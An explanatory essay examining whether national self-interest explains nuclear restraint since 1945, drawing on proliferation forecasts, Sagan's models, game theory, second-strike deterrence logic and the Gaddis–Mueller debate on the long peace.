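# Nuclear deterrence and non-proliferation since 1945: how far national self-interest explains restraint

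## The record since 1945 and the self-interest explanation

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Non-proliferation is the effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Both date from the years after August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

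No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Nuclear-armed great powers have not fought an all-out war with each other either, although Soviet and Chinese troops clashed along their border in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists only nine states with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognizes only the first five as "nuclear-weapon states". The term "nuclear-armed state" covers all nine.

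People often cite this record, lately in arguments about agreements on artificial intelligence, as proof that rival states will cooperate out of self-interest alone. National self-interest here means a government's concern for its own country's survival, security and wealth, as distinct from moral commitment or concern for other countries. Restraint means that a state limits its nuclear weapons, or does not build or use them, when it could do otherwise. Most states could not build a bomb if they tried, so their lack of one is not restraint.

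### How few is nine?

Nine nuclear-armed states looks like a small number mainly in comparison with forecasts from the early 1960s. In an October 1960 debate, John F. Kennedy, then running for president, said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of the next presidential term in 1964 (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). As president, he said in *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963) that he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and perhaps "15 or 20 or 25 nations" at some point in the 1970s.

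*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the second warning to a secret memorandum that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, Israel, India and South Africa did build nuclear explosives, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973, and South Africa later dismantled its six weapons. McNamara also expected a later wave of many more countries as the cost fell by a factor of two to five, but that wave never came.

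American intelligence agencies were less pessimistic at the time. CIA analysts judged in *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) that eight countries besides France could develop a usable nuclear force within a decade, but that only China had started. Burr (2012), in *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities*, quotes their conclusion that there would be no "widespread proliferation" over the next ten years. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed predictions made since the start of the Cold War and found that most, like Kennedy's, were too pessimistic.

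Part of the apparent restraint is therefore forecasting error. A better measure is the number of states that could have built a bomb and did not. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cites an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build one in a crash program. Excluding the nuclear-armed states leaves more than twenty, many of which had considered building weapons. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, reports that most countries that started peaceful nuclear programs seriously considered military ones at some time, and that the overwhelming majority of those that did stopped well short of a weapon.

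### What it takes to build one

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from the nuclei of atoms. In a fission bomb, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction that lasts about a millionth of a second. A thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei, which gives a far larger yield.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and obtaining either is the hard part of building one. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, and weapon designers usually want around 90 percent. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the far more common uranium-238, so an enrichment plant has to separate them, in many stages, by a weight difference of little more than one percent. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons,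 and technicians then have to extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Burr reports that in 1964 American analysts thought Israel's lack of an extraction plant was a main obstacle to its building a bomb. They estimated that it would take two years to build the plant and two more to prepare a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

Money was a lesser barrier. The CIA estimated that a minimal program, yielding one or two small weapons a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first test, and a program of 15 to 30 weapons a year $600–700 million. Its analysts expected political and military aims to matter more than wealth or skill. They also warned that the early stages of the plutonium route look almost the same as a civilian program. This makes a weapons program easy to disguise, but outsiders can also use the overlap to decide which plants to inspect and which exports to withhold.

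### Three versions of the explanation

"Self-interest produced the restraint" can mean three quite different things.

The self-interest explanation can mean that holding back was each state's own best course, with no treaty, inspector or stronger power needed. This version can be called unaided self-interest. A government that expects nuclear retaliation loses by attacking with nuclear weapons, whatever anyone has signed. Building them takes money from other purposes, may frighten neighbors into building their own, and does little for a country that nobody threatens. Potter describes work by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar that is consistent with this view. They found that between 1968 and 2000, states joined the NPT relatively quickly if their surroundings were safe or if a bomb would have been technically or economically difficult for them, while states with more to give up joined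 late. On this view, the treaty largely recorded choices that governments would have made anyway.

The institutional version also requires that governments could find out what the others were doing, since only then did their interests become compatible. In Sagan's account of the NPT, each state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but knows that its neighbors would probably follow, and so abstains if and only if they do. Inspections let it check whether they are abstaining, or at least should give it some warning if they are not. Perkovich (2017), in *The Brittle Nuclear Order*, likewise argues that states accept restraint only in return for something, such as help with peaceful nuclear technology. Self-interest still explains restraint in this version, but only with institutions that someone had to negotiate and fund.

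Where restraint was imposed, the interests that counted were those of the strongest states. Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, argues that Washington worked as hard to keep the bomb from friends, including West Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan, as from adversaries, and that it willingly worked with Moscow against those friends to do so. A weaker state that gives in under pressure is also following its own interest, but its compliance is poor evidence that states of equal power will cooperate.

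These versions lead to different expectations. If unaided self-interest explains the record, most states would continue to forgo nuclear weapons even if the NPT lapsed. If the institutional version is right, restraint should weaken where inspection is poor. If the imposed version is right, restraint should weaken where the great powers lose leverage or choose not to use it.

### Three games

The US Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, a panel that advised President Lyndon Johnson, wrote of a "widespread common interest" in halting the spread of nuclear weapons. Every government would prefer that its neighbors not have them, but it may or may not then forgo them itself. Game theorists have names for the main possibilities.

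In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. For example, if two filling stations face each other across a road, each gains by cutting its price if the other doesn't and has to cut if the other does, so both cut and both earn less.

In a game of chicken, each side wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does. An example is two drivers approaching a one-lane bridge from opposite ends.

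In an assurance game, both sides like mutual cooperation best and hold back only because they fear cooperating alone. For example, two friends who have agreed to swim in a cold lake at dawn both want to go, but neither wants to be there alone, so each gets out of bed only if confident that the other will.

The games differ only in how a player ranks four outcomes:

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
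|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only the other side holds back | Both hold back | Neither holds back | Only one's own side holds back |
| Chicken | Only the other side holds back | Both hold back | Only one's own side holds back | Neither holds back |
| Assurance | Both hold back | Only the other side holds back | Neither holds back | Only one's own side holds back |

In an assurance game, trustworthy information is enough to produce restraint, because neither government wants a bomb program once it knows that its neighbor has none. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by arming even if it knows its neighbor is unarmed, so it will abstain only if the neighbor could detect a breach and respond, making any advantage temporary. The regional rivals in Sagan's account of the NPT face a prisoner's dilemma. Chicken fits crises between nuclear-armed states better than it fits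 decisions to build, since each side in a crisis gains by seeming unable to back down. None of these games describes a government that does best by holding back whatever its rival does. To explain restraint by self-interest alone is to claim that most governments were in this last position.

### Rival explanations, and Sagan's three models

Besides self-interest, restraint may be explained by norms, by domestic politics and leaders, or by chance. Governments may hold back because they think nuclear weapons are wrong, or unfit for a respectable state. National decisions may also be a by-product of ministries, parties, scientists or a single head of government pursuing their own ends. Or the world may have been lucky. Gavin treats luck as a serious hypothesis for why no nuclear war has happened, alongside deterrence and changes unrelated to the bomb, such as the falling value of conquered land.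 He doubts that anyone can prove any of these, since historians are trying to explain an event that did not occur. The length of the record is of limited help. If the chance of nuclear war were one percent every year, independently of other years, the world would still have about a 44 percent chance of getting through 81 years without one.

Sagan sorts the motives for building the bomb into three "models". In the security model, states build it to counter a foreign threat, especially a nuclear one, and refrain when they face no such threat or can rely on a nuclear-armed ally. This model explains proliferation as a chain of responses: the Soviet Union responded to the United States; Britain and France to the Soviet Union; China to the United States; India to China; and Pakistan to India.

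In the domestic politics model, laboratories, armed services and politicians want the weapon for their own reasons and use foreign threats to press for it. Sagan's main case is India, which tested a device in 1974, ten years after China's first test. In the intervening decade, India ran no crash program and made no consistent effort to get another power's protection. The defense minister learned of the final decision ten days before the test and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government was deeply unpopular at the time, and public support for her rose by a third in the following month. These facts suggest a domestic motive, though Sagan concedes that nobody has firm evidence of why she approved the test.

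In the norms model, having or forgoing nuclear weapons symbolizes what kind of state a country is. French leaders often justified their arsenal by the humiliation of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced France out of Egypt, but Sagan points out that they had made the two critical decisions earlier, in December 1954 and May 1955. He gives more weight to France's wish to remain a great power. Ukraine, by contrast, became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and had given them all up by June 1996. Sagan argues that a new nuclear arsenal had once been a mark of rank, but that by then the NPT had made it something that would group a state with Iraq and North Korea. He also calls economic pressure on Ukraine critical.

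He accepts that the security model best explains the largest number of cases, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan.

Only some of these motives are national self-interest as defined above. Security and wealth both qualify, so Ukraine's need for Western money counts. An atomic energy commission protecting its budget is serving its own interest rather than the nation's. Prestige is harder to classify, because a government may value rank for the safety it brings or for its own sake. American estimators of the 1950s and 1960s, as the National Security Archive summarizes them, listed prestige beside "military effectiveness" as a reason to want the bomb. When Charles de Gaulle told a strategist that the only important issue was whether France would remain France, he seems to have meant that rank mattered for its own sake.

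### Keeping the claim from becoming empty

If safety, votes, budgets, pride and a clear conscience all count as interests, then every government has always acted from self-interest, including governments that did opposite things in the same position, and the self-interest explanation rules nothing out. Sagan objects to a milder form of this reasoning, in which scholars see a state build a bomb and look for the threat that "must" have caused it, or see a state stop and look for the threat that must have faded.

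South Africa shows how plausible the self-interest explanation can be. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that Soviet expansion, and the Cuban troops in Angola from 1975, had made a deterrent necessary, and that the end of the Cold War had removed the need. But South African scientists had begun preliminary research in 1971 and tested a scale model, without nuclear material, in May 1974, before the Cuban troops arrived. De Klerk's explanation for giving up the bombs holds up better. Although he asked for a report on dismantling them in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, the 1988 agreement on Namibia's independence had already eased the threat. Even so, his government burned the program's records before announcing that it had existed, which Sagan thinks suggests that it feared what a government led by the African National Congress might inherit.

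Testing the self-interest explanation requires working out a state's security interest from its enemies, allies and technical means before looking at what it did. The informative cases are those where the state's behavior differed from what that interest would lead one to expect, because when the two match, norms, domestic politics or luck could often have produced the same result.

Western Europe in the mid-1950s is such a case. France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland all had the technical potential to build nuclear weapons, lived under the Soviet threat, and had reason to doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for theirs. Of the eight, only France built a bomb. A similar threat cannot by itself explain why France did so and the other seven did not. Norms could explain the difference, but so could American pressure of the kind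 Gavin describes, which would be imposed self-interest. The matching cases for non-use are wars in which a nuclear-armed state faced an opponent that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A defender of the security model can always answer that outsiders underrated the threat a government felt, so judgments made before the outcome was known are better evidence than later ones. McNamara's memorandum, which Lavoy reproduces in part, contains several. McNamara rated the motivation to build nuclear weapons as high for France and China, moderate to high for Israel and Egypt, and low for India unless China's progress changed matters, a condition that makes the rating consistent with India's 1974 test. Egypt had the motive but was more than ten years from a first test. West Germany is harder for the model to explain, because McNamara considered it moderately motivated and it was four or five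 years from a test, yet it never built a bomb.

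## How the threat of retaliation deters attack

Self-interest alone explains a nuclear-armed state's choice not to attack another more easily than it explains other kinds of restraint. A first strike is a surprise nuclear attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. A government planning one has to estimate how many of those weapons would survive, whether the rival's leaders would still be alive and able to reach their forces, whether they would choose to retaliate, and how many of the weapons they launched would get past the attacker's defenses and hit their targets.

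Let r be the chance of retaliation, G the attacker's gain if there is none, and L its net loss if there is. If staying at peace counts as zero, attack pays only when

(1 − r)G > rL

Suppose the attacker would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as it could gain from the attack, so that L = 100G. The condition for attacking becomes 1 − r > 100r, which holds only if r is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. The defender can therefore deter the attack without making retaliation certain, as long as the attacker is less than about 99 percent sure of escaping it.

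The value of peace is not always zero, though. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research institute, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) that Soviet leaders facing defeat in a distant war, revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack might find striking first less risky than waiting. If they would lose 20G by waiting, attacking is the better choice whenever r is below about 21 percent. Fear of attack can also reinforce itself, since each side may strike because it thinks the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling tried to model this "multiplier" effect in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). The remedy in both cases is to keep r close to one. When retaliation is nearly certain, a government loses about 100G by striking first and 20G by waiting, so even a frightened one does better to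 wait.

### What survives a first strike

A state that can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. If it has 1,000 warheads and the attack destroys 95 percent of them, 50 are left, enough to destroy dozens of cities. If it has ten, an equally effective attack leaves one or none. If each weapon has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the rest, the attacker has about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten and essentially no chance of destroying all 1,000. These odds depend heavily on the assumption of independence. An attacker that learned to track every submarine, or that destroyed the only headquarters able to give the order to retaliate, could disable hundreds of weapons at once.

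The strategist Bernard Brodie saw the importance of retaliation within a year of Hiroshima. In *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), he wrote that air defense had worked tolerably well before the atomic bomb because fighter planes and antiaircraft guns could be very effective against bombers, but that they were much less useful once a single bomber could wreck a city. In passages reprinted by Arms Control Wonk (2012), he warned that the bomb would encourage aggression if a state could use it without fear of substantial retaliation in kind. He therefore argued that America's first task was to guarantee that it could retaliate, and that the main purpose of its armed forces had to change from winning wars to averting them.

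By the late 1950s many people assumed that this guarantee already existed. Wohlstetter thought they were wrong. A journalist had claimed that only a madman with 10,000 missiles would attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter calculated that if all 10,000 missiles were aimed at those bombers, each on its own base in a very strong shelter, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. American bombers also spent little time in the air. In 1956 they averaged 31 flying hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs, though it was widely believed that a third of the bombers were aloft and ready for combat at any time. If the United States spread its planes over more bases, an attacker could add missiles at far less expense, because a missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy an unprotected squadron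 costing half a billion.

Surviving an attack is also only one of six requirements Wohlstetter lists for a retaliatory force. The force has to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses there, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Because it has to do all six, its overall chance of success is found by multiplying its chances of meeting each one. A bomber with a 70 percent chance of meeting each of the last five requirements has only a 17 percent chance of completing its mission.

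Submarines are the best way to protect missiles from attack, because an attacker cannot aim at what it cannot find. Wohlstetter agreed that the Polaris missile submarine, then in development, had this advantage, but he expected trouble getting orders to it, since an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centers on land. Submarines were also expensive. A table in McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson on the fiscal 1968 budget puts the ten-year cost of each thousand pounds of missile payload at $4.5 million for the land-based Minuteman II and $14.2 million for Polaris. But for payload that would work and survive a heavy Soviet attack, the cost was $62 million for Minuteman and $31.8 million for Polaris.

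### How much destruction is enough?

McNamara also tried to put a number on L. His standard was "assured destruction", which *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), a speech, defined as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. "Unacceptable" meant killing 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. On the Pentagon's population figures, this meant roughly 50 to 60 million deaths.

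Two of McNamara's former analysts, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the subject, described this threshold as a judgment that he reached and the president and Congress accepted. Nobody derived it from evidence about what Soviet leaders were willing to lose. The judgment seems to have rested partly on diminishing returns. The analysts estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 percent of industry. Another hundred would raise these figures only to 21 and 72 percent, and each additional warhead after that would add less and less damage.

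McNamara said in 1967 that the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert and that 400 of them, if delivered, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Part of the surplus was insurance against losses in a Soviet first strike. The rest followed from his rule that planners should assume the "worst plausible case" about Soviet capabilities and intentions.

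When each of two rivals can destroy the other's society in this way, strategists call the condition mutually assured destruction (MAD).

### Why would anyone believe the threat?

So far r has depended mostly on hardware, but it also depends on whether a leader would give the order to retaliate. It is hard to see why one would. Retaliation does not bring back the dead, and it may provoke further strikes on cities that are still standing. A leader concerned only with the country's survival would do best not to fire, and an attacker who was sure of this could set r at zero.

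In a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Daniel Ellsberg, then at RAND, argued that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is usually harmful or irrational for the side that made them (Ellsberg, 1968). The threatener therefore has to make the threat plausible *enough*.

When the threatened attack is on a nuclear-armed state's own territory, even a very small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter it. In the example above, 1 percent is enough. No attacker could safely put the odds lower than that, because the survivors might want revenge, officers might follow standing orders, or a submarine crew might act on a garbled message. This complicates the self-interest explanation, since the attacker's self-interest favors restraint only because the victim might not act on self-interest alone.

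A threat to retaliate is much harder to believe when the state would be risking its own cities over something less than national survival. The standard example is West Berlin, a Western enclave a hundred miles inside East Germany that Western troops could not have held against a determined assault. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened its status from 1958. An American promise to start a world war over one city was hard to believe, since the United States would be destroyed too.

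Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose can still credibly threaten to take steps that carry a risk of, say, 5 percent of starting one by accident, such as sending troops into a confrontation that neither side fully controls.

The game of chicken shows how this works. Suppose two governments in a crisis can each stand firm or give way, with these payoffs (A's first):

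| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A stands firm** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If standing firm against a firm opponent means certain war, A should do it only if it is more than 99 percent sure that B will give way. A could instead take a smaller step that carries some risk of war but will otherwise make B back down. If A would lose 1 by giving way, this step is worth taking when the risk is below about 2 percent. If A would lose 10 because its own security is at stake, it should accept a risk of up to about 11 percent. A step with a 5 percent risk is therefore believable only from a government with a lot to lose by retreating. Strategists call this willingness to run risks "resolve", and in Schelling's account it affects the outcome of a crisis more than the number of warheads does.

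The method works by creating real danger. Ten crises that each carry a 2 percent risk of war together carry a risk of about 18 percent. The other side may also misread a dangerous step. Gavin, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes a paper on Berlin that Schelling sent President Kennedy in July 1961. Schelling advised that any nuclear weapons used in the crisis should serve "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", with targets chosen for the message that hitting them would send. Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on the president. Gavin objects that Soviet commanders might have mistaken a demonstration strike for the start of a full attack and fired everything they had. That risk would have given Kennedy a reason either to strike massively at the outset or not to strike at all, the same choice he faced before Schelling's advice.

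### The stability-instability paradox

If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, smaller wars may look safer. Brodie suggested in 1946 that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the political crises that lead to war. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the standard version of the problem in 1965. When neither side can disarm the other and both know it, he wrote, they will be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war", and even about limited nuclear use. This is called the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the highest level of violence permits instability below it.

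The same inequality applies to small attacks. Seizing a border district gains much less than disarming a rival would, so the gain G is small and the ratio of the loss from retaliation to the gain, L/G, is enormous. But hardly anyone expects a government to destroy cities over a border district, so the probability of retaliation, r, may be close to zero. The small attack can be worthwhile if r falls by a larger factor than G does.

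Analysts have applied this reasoning to Pakistan's incursion into Indian-held territory at Kargil in 1999 and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They argue that Russia's nuclear arsenal discouraged other states from intervening directly in Ukraine.

Schelling's argument implies the opposite, because if a small war might get out of hand, leaders have reason to avoid small wars too. Which prediction holds depends on how much control leaders think they have. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, concludes that fear of losing control is an essential part of what keeps nuclear-armed states from fighting each other, so mutual deterrence would be weaker if their leaders had perfect control over events. Too little control, however, could cause the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

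### Did secure arsenals change world politics?

In the 1980s some political scientists, most prominently Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz, drew much larger conclusions from second-strike logic. Their theory of the nuclear revolution starts from the claim that military victory is impossible once both sides can retaliate, because even the "loser" can destroy the winner's society. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis said that if the theory was right, the superpowers would be at peace, crises would be rare, neither side would press its advantages to the limit, and political outcomes would have little to do with who had more weapons. An arms race would be pointless, since extra warheads could not bring victory, and allies and strategic territory would matter less. Waltz even argued that the spread of nuclear weapons might be a good thing, though few of his colleagues went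 that far.

The superpowers stayed at peace with each other but continued their arms race. Recent critics of the theory, including Keir Lieber, Daryl Press, Brendan Green, and Austin Long, start from this observation.

Green's book *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) covers 1969 to 1979, when both superpowers already had large nuclear forces and so, according to the theory, should have relaxed. Green went through some 20,000 pages of American records and found that American leaders kept looking for an edge (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021, *Roundtable XXIII-11*). They used arms talks to cap the number of weapons, where the Soviet Union was strong, while competing on quality, where the United States was strong. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they made verification harder. Green thinks this was rational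 because second-strike forces were never as secure as the theory supposed, so a state had to keep improving its weapons to stay able to retaliate. It could also hope for benefits short of victory, such as reassuring its allies or making the other side spend money on defenses.

Hiding weapons also proved harder than most analysts had believed. Long and Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, found that the United States had considerable success, during and after the Cold War, in tracking submarines and mobile missiles that were thought to be safe from attack. Lieber and Press add that better sensors, more accurate missiles and faster data processing are now making arsenals more vulnerable. They also argue that a small arsenal can deter an attack in peacetime but attract one in war. The few weapons the Soviet Union had in the 1950s made an American attack less likely, but the United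 States would have tried to destroy them first if war had broken out anyway.

Analysts disagree about how far this has gone. Gottemoeller, in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), warns that sensors everywhere, combined with large-scale data analysis, may expose even moving targets. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* judged that technology had not yet advanced enough to threaten submarines, bombers and road-mobile missiles.

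One of the two main replies from defenders of the theory is that leaders misunderstood their own situation. Jervis called this "conventionalization", meaning that officials kept applying pre-nuclear ideas, such as the value of superiority and of destroying the enemy's forces, to a world where they no longer made sense. The mistake could sustain itself. An American planner might know that superiority was militarily useless and still want it, in case the Soviets thought otherwise. D'Ambruoso (2021) similarly argues in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* that when no battle can test who is stronger, officials can only imagine how a war would go, and symbols of strength count for more.

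If the theory describes what leaders *should* have done, their failure to do it is not evidence against the theory, but the theory also explains much less of what they did.

The other reply is about the evidence. The political scientist Charles Glaser, reviewing Green's book in the roundtable, argued that the nuclear balance was sturdier than Green claims and that Green underrates the armed services' influence on American policy. Green answered that he had looked for that influence in the documents and found little. In the records of three administrations, civilian leaders repeatedly made the decisions. Glaser concedes that their steady support for weapons aimed at Soviet forces "remains a puzzle". These records are American, however, and two other reviewers asked how well Green's account would fit the Soviet Union or China.

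Scholars disagree less about the central prediction of deterrence theory than their book titles suggest. Avey finds that Green, Lieber and Press all accept that nuclear weapons make major war between nuclear-armed states less likely. Long and Green's evidence is consistent with this. It shows that the United States could have destroyed more of the Soviet force than outsiders realized, but not that any president expected to destroy enough to prevent devastating retaliation. Destroying 95 percent of a force of thousands would not have been enough.

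### How the same interest drives an arms race

Even a small chance of devastating retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, but a defender wants to be nearly certain that it could retaliate, even under the worst assumptions about what the enemy might build. Much of the arms race consisted of building more weapons than deterrence required in order to give defenders that near-certainty.

McNamara's memorandum shows how this happened. He recommended fitting American missiles with multiple independent re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let each missile carry several warheads, to be sure of getting through a large missile defense that the Soviet Union might build. But a missile with several warheads can also attack several missile silos, so MIRVs made Soviet forces look more vulnerable. McNamara recognized that the Soviets seemed to view American forces "as we do theirs, as a potential first strike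 threat". He reasoned that if the Soviet Union spent heavily on missile defense and on large multiple-warhead missiles of its own, a very cautious Soviet planner might conclude that the Soviet Union could kill fewer than 10 percent of Americans after an American first strike. He expected that planner to respond by dispersing missiles, defending their launch sites with interceptors or making the missiles mobile.

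Attempts to limit damage had a similar effect. Any defense that saved American lives in a nuclear war also reduced the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, so Soviet planners could be expected to build more weapons to restore it. McNamara rejected a full defense of the American population as very expensive and probably infeasible, though he left open a lighter one.

Self-interest could therefore deter both superpowers from attacking while giving both a reason to keep building weapons. As long as both could retaliate, each government's best choice was not to attack, whatever the other did. But a government that stopped building alone might lose its ability to retaliate. If both wanted only a secure deterrent, they were in an assurance game. If each preferred an advantage to equality, as Green's records suggest American leaders did, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and reliable information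 about each other's forces would not have been enough to end the arms race.

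## Did nuclear deterrence prevent a great-power war?

Nuclear deterrence prevented a great-power war only if one would have happened without it, and nobody can observe how the years since 1945 would have gone without nuclear weapons. Two governments that can destroy each other have good reason not to attack, but they may also have other reasons, or no wish to attack at all.

### Gaddis and Mueller

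The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the period after 1945 its usual name, the "long peace". In a 1986 article quoted by International Policy Digest, he wrote that the Cold War had produced the century's longest stretch of stability among the great powers. He partly credited nuclear weapons. Leaders tend to start wars when they are optimistic about their chances, and Gaddis argued, in a passage quoted by E-International Relations, that the bomb made such optimism hard for American or Soviet leaders to sustain. A general in 1914 could imagine a short, victorious campaign much more easily than a leader facing an opponent who could burn dozens of cities in an afternoon.

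The political scientist John Mueller replied in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the bomb was not needed to prevent another great-power war. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people and destroyed the three regimes that brought it about, and he argued that fear of another such war was enough to deter anyone who remembered it. A jump from the 50th floor is more frightening than a jump from the 5th, he wrote, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

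The obvious objection is that memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller answered that Germany, Italy and Japan had wanted more territory, whereas after 1945 only the United States and the Soviet Union could start a world war, and they were the two big winners, each dominant in its own sphere. He added that Soviet doctrine favored subversion and revolution over invasion.

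Mueller also thought conventional weapons would have been enough to protect Western Europe. Even if Soviet troops had overrun it, they could not have stopped the United States from mobilizing as it did after 1941 and wearing them down from a base they could not reach. Stalin knew what American industry could do, since it had supplied his army with 409,526 trucks. American nuclear superiority did not prevent the Korean War, which began in 1950 with Stalin's approval or at least his acquiescence. Mueller believed the American response discouraged further attempts of that kind by showing that a small attack could turn into a large war, nuclear or not.

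Some of Mueller's evidence supports Gaddis, however. Mueller says that leaders started both world wars because they expected to avoid a long war of attrition. A government can make that mistake more easily about a conventional war than about a war with hydrogen bombs. The Second World War was also not a disaster for every country that fought it. Mueller reports that American industrial production rose 15 percent a year during the war and that consumer spending grew too. A leader might hope for a similar outcome from another conventional war, but not from a thermonuclear one.

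Mueller conceded that nuclear weapons would probably make a major war less likely if someone like Hitler took over a major power or an unprecedented crisis broke out in Central Europe. He called this "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". So both sides accept that the bomb reduced the risk of war, but they disagree about how large that risk was to begin with.

Other critics of nuclear deterrence point to wars that nuclear-armed states have fought. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who credits the long peace to a centuries-long decline in violence, notes that Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, confident that Britain would not use nuclear weapons on Buenos Aires. The historian Lawrence Freedman replied in Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (2015) that Britain had not tried to deter Argentina, because it did not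 realize it needed to, and that the Argentine junta expected no military response of any kind. Freedman argues that the relevant wars are those that nuclear weapons prevented or kept small.

It is hard to find a period when only nuclear or only conventional deterrence was at work. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, each spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional attack by the other. Their governments evidently did not trust nuclear weapons alone to deter an attack. This fits Mueller's view that conventional strength mattered, but because both sides also had nuclear weapons, nobody observed what conventional strength would have achieved without them.

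Gaddis and Mueller both explain the peace by national self-interest, but they differ over when self-interest produces restraint. In Mueller's account, it was enough that the strongest states were satisfied with what they had and remembered the damage a world war had done. If he is right, a rising power that wants to change borders might not be restrained at all. If Gaddis is right, self-interest can restrain even dissatisfied rivals, but only when each can see that a war would ruin it.

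### Is the peace unusual?

If long gaps between great-power wars are common, there may be little for either theory to explain. Estimates of how surprising the Cold War peace was vary widely. The political scientist Jack Levy reported a calculation that, going by the previous five centuries, the leading states had about a 0.5 percent chance of avoiding war with each other for the 44 years after 1945. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, instead looked at pairs of major powers since 1816. They found that a little under a third of all the years of peace between such pairs were the start of at least 42 more years of peace, the time from the 1947 crisis over Berlin to the fall of the Wall. Britain and France avoided war with each other for 125 years, through two arms races and repeated invasion scares.

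Siverson and Ward also question when the peace began. Chinese troops fought American, British and French troops in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and the Correlates of War project, whose data most researchers use, classes China as a major power from 1950. By that definition, the Korean War was a great-power war, though China did not yet have nuclear weapons. Starting the count in 1953 cuts the Cold War peace from 42 years to 36, which makes it less remarkable.

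Their method probably makes long periods of peace look more ordinary than they are. The stretches overlap, so one long friendship counts dozens of times. Many of the stretches also run past 1945, so their standard for what is normal includes the peace they are trying to judge.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) treats the whole world as one system, which avoids having to choose pairs of states. It uses the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, at intervals that looked random. The wars varied so much in size that an average means little. A quarter of them killed at least 26,625 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

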